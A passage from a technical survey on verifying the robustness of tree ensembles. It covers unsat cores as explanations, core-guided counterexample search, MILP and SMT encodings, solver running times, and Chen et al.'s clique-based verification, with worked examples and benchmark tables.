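The robustness query with ε = 0 is trivially unsatisfiable because the model can't give one input two classes, so only the core is informative. The core is a set of features whose exact values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take.

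Their formula uses the expected label rather than the predicted class, so for a misclassified input it would be satisfiable and have no core. An encoder meant to explain misclassifications as well needs to use the predicted class.

A core at ε = 0 doesn't explain robustness over a region. In the example, {x1} and {x2} are both cores at ε = 0, but {x1} is not one at ε = 1.5. However, if a set of features suffices when each can move by ε, it also suffices when they are fixed.

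The experiments used random forests trained with scikit-learn, and Z3 as the solver. MNIST, the largest dataset, consists of images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

| Dataset | Features | Average core size | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 30 | 12 | 16.2 s |
| Bank loan | 11 | 3 | 2.0 s |
| Credit | 23 | 13 | 14.4 s |
| Heart | 13 | 7 | 0.7 s |
| Breast | 9 | 4 | 0.5 s |
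| MNIST | 784 | 105 | 70.4 s |

For MNIST, 105 pixels, about 13% of the image, are enough to guarantee the predicted digit. They lie mostly around the digit's outline, and none are in the corners. Ma and colleagues call their cores minimal but do not mention turning on Z3's minimization, and without it some of these pixels may be unnecessary.

### The same sets under another name

Researchers in explainable AI study these cores as abductive explanations. Izza and Marques-Silva define one as a minimal set of features whose values alone guarantee the prediction. They find it the same way, encoding the forest and the change of class as hard clauses and each feature's value as a soft clause that the solver may drop, then extracting a minimal unsatisfiable set.

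Their example is a forest of three trees that predicts heart disease. The patient has blocked arteries, poor circulation, chest pain and a weight of 70. The forest predicts disease by two votes to one. Blocked arteries and chest pain together guarantee this prediction, so circulation and weight can take any value. Changing either blocked arteries or chest pain alone can change the prediction, so each is a "contrastive explanation", the name in this field for a minimal correction set. The duality holds here too, since the only minimal hitting set of {blocked arteries} and {chest pain} contains both features.

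Checking whether a given set of features is an abductive explanation requires an "unsat" result to prove that the set suffices, and a "sat" result for every feature in it to prove that the set is minimal. Izza and Marques-Silva prove that for random forests this check is complete for DP, the class of problems that combine these two kinds of question, so a fast method for all forests is unlikely to exist. In practice, their SAT encoding usually finds an explanation in a fraction of a second, and on average it was more than ten times faster than Anchor, a sampling method that offers no guarantee.

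An easier problem is to find features that settle a majority of the trees one by one. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, call a minimal set of such features a majoritary reason. A program can find one in polynomial time because it can check each tree separately, but the set can be larger than necessary. At (4, 6), fixing x1 settles only tree A and fixing x2 settles only tree B, so a majoritary reason needs both features. Either feature alone would guarantee the class, but checking the trees separately cannot show this. The proof relies on the fact that B and C cannot both vote against the class when x1 is fixed, and A and C cannot both do so when x2 is fixed. Bounia and Setitra (2025), in *Computing Improved Explanations for Random Forests*, generalize the idea to sets that settle at least k trees, where k is a majority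 or more.

*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) uses correction sets. It translates the forest into a logical circuit and computes the smallest number of features that must change to flip the decision, which it calls the decision's robustness. It also finds every way to flip the decision by changing only that many features. For (4, 6) the robustness is 2, since changing x1 or x2 alone never flips the class. This number doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so a decision can have high robustness in this sense and a very small r*.

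*VeriX* (2022), a method for neural networks, uses ε differently. It keeps the features in the explanation fixed and lets the others change by at most ε. If the input is robust at that ε, the explanation is empty, so this version is most useful where a robustness proof fails. In the example at ε = 2.1, the input is no longer robust, but fixing either x1 or x2 restores the guarantee. *VeriX* also produces counterexamples without extra computation, since the solver finds one each time a feature turns out to be necessary.

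### Searching for a counterexample along the cores

If every core has to block every flip, a search for a flip has to break the cores. Ma and colleagues use this to decide which features to change. Each feature i has its own limit τi, which starts at zero:

1. Run the solver on the region |xi − oi| ≤ τi.
2. If the result is "unsat", get a core and raise τi by a fixed step for each feature in it.
3. Repeat until the result is "sat".

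Widening only features outside the core would be pointless, because the core would still be contradictory.

In the example with steps of 0.5, suppose the solver returns the core {x2} as long as that core is valid. The search widens the range of x2 four times, until it runs from 4 to 8. The limits on x2 then no longer suffice, and the core becomes {x1}. After two more steps x1 can reach 3, and the solver finds the point (3, 4). The final region runs from 3 to 5 on x1, half the width it would have if both features had grown together.

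By contrast, the search in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making* (2021) widens the whole region by 1% at a time, so doubling its size takes about 70 queries.

Ma and colleagues keep τi at zero for features that can't change, such as age. If a core contains only such features, the search can never succeed, and their published loop would run forever. A program should instead stop and report the core, which proves that no change to the other features can alter the decision.

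The rest of the method is inexact. It draws random points from the final region, keeps those whose class differs from that of the original input, and moves each one back towards that input for as long as its class stays different. The closest resulting point is the starting point for Opt-attack, an existing attack that needs only the predicted classes and searches for a better direction. Random sampling can fail. In the example, the only point in the final region with a different class is the corner (3, 4), which sampling will practically never hit. Starting from the solver's counterexample would avoid this.

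Ma and colleagues compared their method with Opt-attack alone, which starts from examples of other classes in the dataset:

| Dataset | Distance, Opt-attack | Distance, with cores | Time, Opt-attack | Time, with cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 14,943.6 | 8,312.9 | 46.7 s | 47.9 s |
| Bank loan | 25.5 | 7.8 | 37.6 s | 38.5 s |
| Credit | 23,522.5 | 628.8 | 160.2 s | 86.7 s |
| Heart | 8.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 s | 9.9 s |
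| Breast | 5.7 | 5.1 | 55.0 s | 30.3 s |
| MNIST | 387.4 | 36.5 | 69.8 s | 98.2 s |

Using cores led to closer counterexamples on all six datasets. They were closer by a factor of more than ten on MNIST and almost 40 on the credit data, but only by about 10% on the heart and breast data. The features aren't on a common scale, so the large distances for the lending and credit data probably come mostly from amounts of money.

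It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the cores. Opt-attack had to start from at most 1,000 existing examples, while the core method could start from any point in a region close to the input. Widening all features equally would also have provided a close starting point, and comparing the core method with that would have isolated the effect of the cores. The attack also gives only an upper bound on r*, not its exact value.

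These counterexamples can serve as advice to rejected loan applicants. For one applicant, the core method suggested lowering the loan by 0.7%, raising the interest rate by 1.6%, lowering the monthly installment by 0.1% and raising income by 0.18%. Opt-attack alone suggested an interest rate 21.6% higher and a loan description 8% shorter, among other changes. The core method's smaller changes are easier to make, but an applicant doesn't usually set the interest rate, and the formula doesn't include the installment's dependence on the loan and the rate. That such small changes flip the decision also shows that it is very fragile.

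### Whether a core measures importance

Ma and colleagues interpret the features in a core as the ones that influence the prediction most. They also note that cores are not unique and that they compute only one for efficiency. These two positions are hard to reconcile because, at ε = 0.5, the core {x2} would make x2 important and x1 unimportant, while the equally valid core {x1} would do the reverse.

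The problem gets worse with more features. In a voting forest of 101 trees, each tree could test a different feature and vote for the predicted class only while that feature keeps its value. Fixing any 51 features then guarantees the prediction, so any 51 form a core, and there are about 2 × 10^29 such cores. All the features matter equally, but each core includes only about half of them. Reporting that "51 of the 101 features are important" would therefore be misleading, because those 51 are just the ones the solver selected. The 105 pixels of an MNIST image could be a similar case, since neighbouring pixels often carry much the same information.

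Averaging over many inputs doesn't necessarily help. If the deletion algorithm always tries x1 first, it drops x1 and keeps x2 at every input where either feature would do. Trying the features in a different random order each time would remove this bias, though any single core would still depend on the order drawn.

Ma and colleagues build an importance score for the whole model on such cores. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who work together. Here the players are features. For a class c, the worth of a set of features S is:

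```
Ω(S)  =  (inputs of class c whose core contains all of S)
         − (inputs of other classes whose core contains all of S)
```

The score of a feature f is the weighted average of Ω(S ∪ {f}) − Ω(S) over all sets S of other features. With many features there are too many sets to evaluate, so the method samples them.

Oddly, under this definition an input contributes nothing to the score of a feature f in its core, because adding f to S doesn't change whether the core contains the set. For a single input of class c with the core {x2}, x2 gets 0 and x1 gets −1. In general, with n features, an input of class c whose core has k features subtracts 1/(n − k) from the score of every feature outside the core, and an input of another class adds the same amount. The ranking still makes some sense, because features that are often in the cores of class c lose less. But the sign of a score, which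 Ma and colleagues plot as a positive or negative influence on the prediction, depends partly on how many inputs each class has.

To test the ranking, they replaced the top features with their average values, retrained the forest and measured its mean accuracy over 30 random shuffles of the data. Accuracy kept falling as they replaced more features. This supports the ranking to some extent, but removing useful features in almost any order should lower accuracy.

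The features outside a core can take any combination of values that the formula allows, including impossible ones such as a negative weight for a patient. A feature can therefore end up in a core solely because of a counterexample that could never occur. Adding realistic limits for all features to the background would make the cores smaller and more relevant. Chen and colleagues also use their clique method to look for features that can change freely without affecting the prediction.

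It is more reliable to check all cores at once. Huang and colleagues study feature relevancy, which is whether a given feature appears in at least one abductive explanation. This matters for sensitive features such as age or gender, where a regulator may want proof that no explanation of a decision includes them. Their method uses the fact that a feature t is relevant if some set of features guarantees the prediction with t but not without it, because every core inside that set must then contain t. The same condition applies to a region. In the example at ε = 0.5, {x1} is such a set for x1. At ε = 1.5 there is none, since {x1} alone does not guarantee the prediction and {x1, x2} still guarantees it after x1 is removed.

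Finding such a set is hard because there are exponentially many candidates, and checking each one takes a solver call. Huang and colleagues prove that for random forests the problem belongs to a class widely believed to be harder than NP-complete problems such as SAT. Their algorithm picks a candidate, checks it with a SAT solver and uses each failure to rule out others. It was orders of magnitude faster than general solvers for formulas with "for all" and "there exists".

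Checking whether a feature is in every core is much easier. By the duality, it is exactly when freeing that feature alone makes a flip possible. The encoder removes the feature's constraint, keeps all the others and runs the solver once. A "sat" result means that every proof of robustness must use the feature. Testing every pixel of an MNIST image takes 784 queries, and the result doesn't depend on which core the solver finds. In the example, x2 passes this test at ε = 1.5, but neither feature does at ε = 0.5. In the forest of 101 trees, no feature passes, although all are relevant.

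## How running time grows and where solvers stop

Finding r* by binary search takes about a dozen solver calls, and testing which pixels of an MNIST image belong to every core takes 784. Whether either is practical depends on the time per call, which ranges in published results from less than a millisecond to more than a day.

### Why no known method is fast for every ensemble

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree ensemble has any input with a positive total is NP-complete. A solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one would also give fast methods for SAT and many other hard problems. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows at most like a power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe that none exists.

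Checking a solution takes one run through the trees. To prove that finding one is hard, Kantchelian and colleagues translate 3SAT, the version of SAT with three parts in each clause, into a tree ensemble. Each true/false variable becomes a feature that counts as true above 0.5, and each clause becomes a small tree. In a formula with three clauses, the clause p ∨ ¬q ∨ r turns into this tree:

```
+1  if p > 0.5
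otherwise  +1  if q ≤ 0.5
otherwise  +1  if r > 0.5
otherwise  −3
```

The tree outputs −3 only if its clause is false. The total is therefore 3 if all three clauses hold, and at most 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 if any clause is false. So some input gives a positive total exactly when the formula is satisfiable. With m clauses, the last leaf holds −m, and the total is either m or at most −1.

The same trees also turn satisfiability into a robustness question. An input of zeros and ones that makes some clause false has a negative total. At ε = 1, every feature can reach both sides of 0.5, so the region around it contains every possible assignment. The input is then robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so a complete verifier that was always fast would also be a fast SAT solver. The problem remains even when trees are shallow, because the trees used here have only three tests and four leaves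 each.

This result is about the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that ensembles trained on real data may be much easier, and they built an exact method to test this.

### The usual exact rival: MILP

Their method writes the search for r* as a mixed-integer linear program. For the three-tree example at (4, 6), the threshold variables t3, t5, u4 and u8 become numbers that must be 0 or 1. Each leaf also gets a variable between 0 and 1, numbered in the order in which the tree's rule lists the leaves:

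```
minimize   b
order:     t3 ≤ t5        u4 ≤ u8
tree A:    A1 = t5        A2 = 1 − t5
tree B:    B1 = u4        B2 = 1 − u4
tree C:    C1 = t3        C2 + C3 = 1 − t3        C2 ≤ u8 ≤ 1 − C3
class:     A1 − A2 − B1 + B2 − C1 + C2 − C3 ≤ −1
distance:  t3 + (1 − t5) ≤ b        2·u4 + 2·(1 − u8) ≤ b
```

The tree lines set one leaf per tree to 1 and the others to 0. The class line makes the total negative. The distance lines encode that x1 must move by 1 to reach either of its thresholds, and x2 by 2. The smallest possible b is r*, so no binary search is needed.

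A MILP solver first drops the requirement that the threshold variables be whole numbers. This "linear relaxation" is quick to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on r*. If a threshold variable comes out as a fraction, the solver creates two branches, one with the variable set to 0 and one with it set to 1, and repeats the process on each. It abandons a branch when the branch's lower bound is no better than the best solution so far. The solver needs to branch only on threshold variables, because once they are all 0 or 1, the leaf variables must be too.

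In the example, the relaxation already gives the exact answer. Substituting the tree lines into the class line turns it into:

```
(t3 + 1 − t5) + (u4 + C3) ≥ 2
```

The order constraints keep each bracket at or below 1, so both must equal 1. The second bracket can equal 1 only if b is at least 2. The tree-by-tree bound was only 1. The linear relaxation gives a tighter bound because t3 ≤ t5 and u8 ≤ 1 − C3 prevent trees A and C from both outputting −1 when x2 is at most 8.

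With large ensembles, the relaxation usually leaves a gap, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. But a MILP run that stops early still provides a lower bound on r* and, if it has found a solution, an upper bound, whereas a single SMT query that times out provides neither. However, MILP solvers use rounded arithmetic and allow tiny violations of the constraints. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore add a margin of 10^−4 at the thresholds, so their results are slightly less exact than Z3's.

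They ran the method with the commercial solver Gurobi on 100 MNIST images, using models that classify digits as 2 or 6. Running times were acceptable for ordinary models, including one with 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and a forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. They then trained a more robust model, with 1,000 trees of depth 6, by adding altered images at every round of boosting. Gurobi was still searching after a day on a six-core 3.2 GHz machine, so for this model they report the best solution found after an hour, which gives only an upper bound on r*. Both the depth and the training had changed, so it isn't clear which change made the search so much harder.

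### What makes a query expensive

The number of leaf combinations a solver may have to consider is at most the product of the number of leaves that the perturbation region touches in each tree. If the region touches two leaves in each of a hundred trees, this product is 2^100, or about 10^30. With four leaves per tree, it is about 10^60. More trees add factors to the product, and deeper trees and a larger ε make the factors bigger.

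Many of these combinations are impossible, especially when there are few features. The unconstrained XGBoost model that Kumar checked for lateral spreading has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves, which allows about 10^137 combinations. But its 2,280 tests use only four features, so they divide the input space into at most about 10^11 cells. That is still too many to list one by one, but the reduction helps explain why most queries took less than five seconds. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a single threshold per pixel produces 2^784 cells.

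Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani saw this effect when they used VoTE to count all the regions with constant output. On vehicle collision data with six features, the number of regions stayed far below the theoretical limit. On MNIST, they stopped the count after 72 hours for an ensemble of five trees of depth 10. Trees trained on images share few features, so their conditions seldom contradict each other.

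A larger ε usually makes a query harder, but only up to a point. Gisolfi ran TEA on more than 100,000 inputs from a radiation detection system, with over 300 features. The width of the region was a multiple of each feature's standard deviation:

| Multiple | Proved robust | Average solving time | Longest solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.4% | 0.05 ms | 6 ms |
| 0.01 | 22.3% | 2.1 ms | 48 ms |
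| 0.1 | 6.1% | 7.5 ms | 81 ms |
| 0.46 | 1.2% | 8.2 ms | 252 ms |
| 1 | 0.1% | 6.2 ms | 196 ms |

The times fall again at the end, probably because a very large region contains so many counterexamples that the solver soon finds one.

Long sums cause a different difficulty for SMT solvers. In the encoding with output variables, a tree with no chosen leaf can output any number, so the solver can't use the sum to rule anything out until every tree has a leaf. Bounding each tree's output by its lowest and highest leaf values helps, but the solver may still have to fix the leaves of many trees before it can rule out a negative total.

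An artificial example shows how bad this can get. Take 50 features and give each one its own pair of trees:

```
+1 if xi ≤ 5, otherwise −1
−1 if xi ≤ 3, otherwise +1
```

The trees in a pair can't both output −1, so each pair adds up to 0 or 2 and the total is never negative. A solver that reasons only about individual leaves and the overall sum doesn't use these pair totals. Whenever every feature is either at most 3 or above 5, exactly 50 trees output +1 and the total is 0. From one such case, the solver can learn that no counterexample has +1 from all of those 50 trees. But each of the 2^50 cases has a different set of 50 trees, so the solver has to rule them out separately. At a million per second, this would take more than 35 years. The linear relaxation of the MILP needs no branching here, because t3 ≤ t5 makes the total of each pair at least 0.

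Real ensembles are less regular than this example, and a solver may simplify the formula before it starts searching. The example still shows why two exact methods can take very different amounts of time to answer the same question.

### Where VeriGB runs out of time

Einziger and colleagues tested VeriGB on a virtual machine with 36 cores at 2.4 GHz and 150 GB of memory. They gave Z3 ten minutes per input. On the King County house price data, they trained models with 50 to 500 trees and depths from 3 to 10, and checked 200 houses. No inputs timed out on models with fewer than 500 trees, but 16% did at 500 trees.

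Handwritten digits were harder. These are the results for 200 MNIST images when each pixel's brightness could change by 1 on a 256-step scale:

| Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Proved robust | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 87.9% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 50 | 92.4% | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 20 | 94.8% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 8 | 50 | 96.4% | 53.5% | 40.5% | 6% |
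| 8 | 100 | 97.0% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 95.6% | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | 96.7% | 53% | 38.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The trees are probably counted per class, as in scikit-learn, so a query for the largest models compares two sums of 100 trees each.

The two most accurate models also had the most timeouts. For the one with depth 10 and 100 trees, the share of robust images could be anywhere from 15% to 75%. The 20-tree model of the same depth has an exact share of 39.5%, which falls within that range, so there is no way to tell which of the two is more robust.

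Adding trees seems to increase running time more than adding depth does. Einziger and colleagues also compared five models with nearly the same accuracy, between 95.6% and 95.8%. The model with 100 trees of depth 4 timed out on 3% of the queries, while the one with 18 trees of depth 20 never timed out. This may be partly because the deep model had counterexamples for 72.5% of the images, compared with 44% for the shallow one, and finding a counterexample is often quicker than proving that none exists.

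Timeouts barely depended on ε. When each pixel could change by 5 instead of 1, the share of timeouts for the largest model rose only from 60% to 62.5%. For the model with depth 10 and 50 trees, VeriGB proved 46% of the images robust at ε = 5 but only 39.6% at ε = 3. Robustness at 5 implies robustness at 3, so at least 46% must be robust at 3 if the images were the same. Whether a query finishes in time therefore depends partly on chance, and carrying proofs over to smaller values of ε would resolve some timeouts without more solving.

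Difficulty also depends on more than the number of features. The traffic sign images have 3,072 features, about four times as many as MNIST, yet the solver timed out on only 1% of the 860 images, even with large models. Einziger and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### What TEA's totals mean

Gisolfi reports solver times for whole test sets. One consists of 3,000 simulated vehicle trajectories with six features, scaled so that an ε of 0.05 is a change of about 5%. The other has 10,500 MNIST images, in which every pixel's brightness could change by 1. For voting forests of 25 trees, the times were:

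| Maximum depth | Collisions, total | Per input | MNIST, total | Per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 s | 0.001 s | 111 s | 0.01 s |
| 10 | 133 s | 0.04 s | 8,900 s | 0.85 s |
| 15 | 1,145 s | 0.38 s | 109,361 s | 10.4 s |
| 20 | 1,950 s | 0.65 s | 141,558 s | 13.5 s |

The total of 141,558 seconds is over 39 hours, but each image can be checked independently, so Gisolfi could check them in parallel within a few hours. Running time grows more slowly at the largest maximum depths, probably because many branches run out of training examples before they reach the limit.

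Going from 20 to 25 trees at depth 20 doubled the solver time on the collision data, from 965 to 1,950 seconds. A forest of 25 trees is still small, as scikit-learn's default is 100. If the time kept doubling with every five trees, a forest of 100 would need about six hours per input. Two forest sizes are too few for a reliable forecast, but they show that judging large forests by small ones is risky.

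Gisolfi compares these totals with VoTE's, which are 286 seconds at depth 10 and 2,520 at depth 20 for 25 trees. The comparison is indirect because Gisolfi copied VoTE's times from Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, who had measured them on a desktop computer with their own forests. Two forests with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth can take very different amounts of time to verify. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani retrained theirs with 750,000 additional noisy examples, VoTE's time for 25 trees of depth 20 rose from 2,520 to 53,387 seconds. They found that the trees trained without noise had many short branches, which leave fewer combinations to check.

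TEA's totals also seem to leave out the time for writing the formulas. In the radiation experiment, writing the formulas and the other steps outside the solver took about 0.6 seconds per input, far longer than the solving. Gisolfi wrote the encoder for convenience and expects a faster one is possible.

### Boosted trees against random forests

The most systematic measurements of MILP verification times come from a study of robust training, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025). Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos used the formulation by Kantchelian and colleagues with the open-source solver SCIP, on a single processor core. Their six datasets ranged from 178 wines to samples of 10,000 from large collections on malware and card fraud.

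They began with ordinary random forests of 5 to 125 trees, with depths from 3 to 9. Verification time grew exponentially, or at least like a high power, with both depth and number of trees. Forests with a tenth of the trees were 10 to more than 1,000 times faster to verify.

They then verified models from eight training methods, six of which aim to make the trees more robust. Verification took from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. On each dataset, models from the slowest method took about a hundred times as long to verify as those from the fastest. Ordinary forests took roughly ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees. The fastest methods for training robust forests produced models that took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

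These times depend on ε, which Gerlach and colleagues set for each dataset so that about a tenth of an ordinary forest's correct predictions could be changed. This gave values as low as 0.00015, for the fraud data. Larger regions could take much longer to verify. Two of the training methods are missing from the results for the three largest datasets, mostly because they exceeded the 48-hour limit.

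The advantage of boosted trees is not entirely clear either. Gerlach and colleagues tuned the depth and number of trees separately for each method, so the models differed in size. They doubt that size explains the whole difference, but did not test this.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani did compare models with the same number of trees and the same maximum depth, and boosted trees were again easier. With 25 trees of depth 10, VoTE took 69 seconds for the boosted model and 286 for the forest. However, they trained the boosted trees with CatBoost, which by default uses the same test at every node on a level. A CatBoost tree of depth 10 so has only ten different tests, while an ordinary tree of that depth can have 1,023. The result may not hold for XGBoost or scikit-learn.

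### SMT, SAT and MILP on the same models

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of solver on the same models. Each had to find the nearest input with a chosen class under the L1 norm, which for two classes is the same as finding r* for that norm. The four methods were MACE, which is Karimi and colleagues' binary search with the SMT solver Z3; a MILP with Gurobi; a MaxSAT encoding with the SAT solver CaDiCaL; and the paper's own method, CPCF, which uses constraint programming.

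In constraint programming, each variable has a short list of possible values, and the solver removes values that can't be part of a solution. In the three-tree example, x1 would have three values, for "up to 3", "between 3 and 5" and "above 5". CPCF runs on Google's CP-SAT, which combines constraint programming with techniques from SAT solving and linear programming.

The standard test used ensembles of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 5 on ten datasets, with 250 searches per dataset for each type of ensemble. Each search had eight threads and 15 minutes. The best method depended on the ensemble:

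- For forests that vote, MaxSAT solved the most searches and was the fastest.
- For forests that average and for XGBoost models, CPCF was the fastest. MILP was about as fast if the time for building the model didn't count.
- MACE was far behind on both types of forest and doesn't support XGBoost models.

CPCF and MILP both solved over 99% of the searches for every type of ensemble. For averaging forests, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across datasets, and MILP's ranged from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. MACE came first in one of the 3,380 rankings that Khouna and colleagues made across all the experiments, which went up to 500 trees and a depth of 8.

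MaxSAT does poorly on averaging forests and boosted trees in this comparison, whereas the MaxSAT method of Ignatiev and colleagues was faster than SMT on boosted models. The results differ because their method optimizes over the leaf values, which it puts in soft clauses. In the search for the nearest input, the soft clauses have to measure the distance, so the leaf values must go into hard constraints, which become very large when written as clauses. A yes/no robustness query at a fixed ε has no distance to minimize, so its soft clauses can carry the leaf values, and MaxSAT may do much better on it.

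SMT's poor result reflects MACE's search and encoding as well as Z3. MACE solves a series of queries to narrow down the distance, while a robustness check at a fixed ε needs only one query per rival class. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, recommends the same methods for the same settings, but in almost the same words, so it probably isn't independent evidence.

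No published study seems to have timed SMT, SAT and MILP solvers on the same models for robustness at a fixed ε under the L∞ norm. For boosted trees and averaging forests, existing results favour MILP or constraint programming over SMT for computing the exact distance. Chen and colleagues report further speedups over MILP with their clique search, which can also stop early with a lower bound on r*.

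## Chen et al. (2019): verification as a search for cliques

Like the solver-based methods, Chen and colleagues' method checks whether any input in the perturbation region gets a different class. It builds a graph from the leaf boxes and searches it for cliques, instead of writing a formula for an SMT solver. On large ensembles it can stop the search early and still return a lower bound on r*.

### One tree in linear time

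For a single decision tree, r* is easy to compute. The class changes only if the input moves into a leaf with another class, so r* is the distance to the nearest such leaf box. To enter a box, each feature outside its interval has to move just far enough to get inside. The L∞ distance to the box is the largest of these moves.

Tree C outputs +1 at (4, 6) and has two leaves with −1:

```
x1 ≤ 3                 x1 moves by 1, x2 by 0      distance 1
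x1 > 3 and x2 > 8      x1 moves by 0, x2 by 2      distance 2
```

For tree C alone, r* is therefore 1.

Computing every box first and then every distance takes O(nd) time for a tree with n nodes and d features. Computing the distances on the way down the tree takes only O(n), because each test narrows the interval of just one feature. The distance to a child's box is therefore the larger of the distance to its parent's box and the distance this feature must move to enter its narrowed interval.

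Applying this to each tree separately does not give r* for an ensemble, because the trees have to reach their low values at the same input.

### Leaves as nodes, overlaps as edges

For an ensemble, the graph has a node for each leaf whose box meets the perturbation region, and an edge between two nodes if their boxes overlap. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so all edges run between different trees. In the three-tree example at ε = 1.5, five leaves meet the region. With the same numbering as in the MILP, they are:

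| Node | Leaf box | Value | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | x1 ≤ 5 | +1 | B2, C1, C2 |
| A2 | x1 > 5 | −1 | B2, C2 |
| B2 | x2 > 4 | +1 | A1, A2, C1, C2 |
| C1 | x1 ≤ 3 | −1 | A1, B2 |
| C2 | x1 > 3 and x2 ≤ 8 | +1 | A1, A2, B2 |

The only edge missing between different trees is the one from A2 to C1. Three cliques have one leaf from each tree:

```
A1, B2, C1:     1 + 1 − 1 = 1
A1, B2, C2:     1 + 1 + 1 = 3
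A2, B2, C2:    −1 + 1 + 1 = 1
```

All three sums are positive, so the input is robust. The combination A2, B2, C1 would have a sum of −1, but it isn't a clique.

This argument works only if every clique corresponds to an input that reaches all of its leaves. In general, every pair of shapes in a set can overlap without any point lying in all of them. For example, any two sides of a triangle meet at a corner, but no point lies on all three.

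With boxes, though, if every pair overlaps, they all share a point. On any one feature, each box has an interval, and the interval with the largest left end, L, overlaps all the others. Their right ends therefore lie beyond L, so the points just above L lie in every interval. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in every box. The perturbation region is a box too, so if the leaf boxes overlap in pairs and each one meets the region, they all share a point inside it.

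The argument fails for oblique trees. Any two of the regions x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 and x1 + x2 > 1 overlap, but no input lies in all three.

The same property makes the cliques easier to list. The program starts with the overlapping pairs of leaves from the first two trees. The intersection of each pair is also a box, so the program can treat the pair as a single node and compare it with the leaves of the third tree, and so on. It immediately discards pairs that don't overlap, which also rules out every larger combination containing them.

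### Few trees or few features

For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues prove that exact verification takes at most this much time:

```
min{ O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d) }
```

The first term counts the ways to choose one leaf from each tree. The second comes from a known limit on the number of largest cliques in a graph of d-dimensional boxes. Roughly, each of the Kn leaf boxes has two sides per feature, so together they divide the range of each feature into about 2Kn pieces and the input space into about (2Kn)^d cells. No two of these cliques can share a cell, so the number of cells limits the number of cliques.

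With few trees, the first term is small regardless of the number of features. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 leaf combinations, but ten such trees have about 10^18.

The number of trees probably has to appear in the exponent of the running time. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, study a closely related problem, checking whether fixing certain features guarantees the prediction. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm for this problem has a running time bounded by a fixed power of the model's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of trees. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to analyse than many shallow ones. VeriGB's timeouts are consistent with this, as they seemed to depend more on the number of trees than on their depth.

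The second term is the useful one when there are few features. For Kumar's four-feature model with 2,380 leaves, it is (2 × 2,380)^4, or about 5 × 10^14. That is still very large, but doubling the number of trees multiplies it by only 16. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the same doubling would multiply it by 2^784.

Computational geometry gives a better bound on running time when there are few features. The "weighted depth" problem is to find the point where the boxes containing it have the largest total weight. Finding an ensemble's maximum output is a special case in which each leaf's box is weighted by the leaf's value, because each input lies in exactly one box per tree and the weights of those boxes add up to the output. According to *Tight Hardness Results for Maximum Weight Rectangles* (2016), the problem can be solved for N boxes in d dimensions in O(N^(d/2)) time. For Kumar's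 model, N^(d/2) is 2,380², or about 5.7 million. The actual number of steps would be some multiple of this, but the check looks feasible. No verifier for tree ensembles seems to use this algorithm.

### Merging trees a few at a time

Listing every clique takes too long for ensembles with hundreds of trees and features. Chen and colleagues therefore merge the trees in small groups and use a simple bound for the rest:

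1. Split the trees into groups of T.
2. In each group, list the cliques with one leaf per tree. Turn each clique into a new node whose box is the intersection of the leaf boxes and whose value is the sum of the leaf values.
3. Treat each group as a single tree and repeat steps 1 and 2, for L levels in total.
4. Add up the lowest value from each remaining group.

A positive total proves the input robust. After L levels, each group contains up to T^L trees. Without merging, the method is the fast tree-by-tree verifier described at the beginning. Once all the trees are in one group, the result is exact. The program can stop at any level in between and still give a sound bound.

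In the example at ε = 1.5, the result depends on which trees are merged:

| Groups | Lowest value in each group | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B; C | −1, +1, −1 | −1 | inconclusive |
| A and B; C | 0, −1 | −1 | inconclusive |
| A and C; B | 0, +1 | +1 | robust |

Merging A with B does not help, because both of A's leaves overlap B2. Merging A with C removes the impossible pair of A2 and C1, which is enough to prove the input robust. The published algorithm groups the trees in the order they appear in the model, so with T = 2 it would merge A with B first and need a second level to complete the proof.

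Chen and colleagues also describe a tighter version of step 4. The program looks for the lowest-valued path that visits one node in each group along existing edges, instead of adding up the lowest values. This accounts for overlaps between neighbouring groups but ignores all others. In the example, the program can now prove robustness without merging if the groups are in the order A, C, B, because there is no edge from A2 to C1. It still can't with the order A, B, C, because the path can go from A2 through B2 to C1.

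The method finds a lower bound on r* with a ten-step binary search on ε. It raises the bound only when it proves robustness at the ε being tested, so the bound never exceeds r*. In the example, the search approaches 1 without merging, and 2, the exact r*, if A and C are merged.

With more than two classes, the method checks each rival separately, as VeriGB does, and keeps the smallest bound.

### How tight and how fast the bounds are

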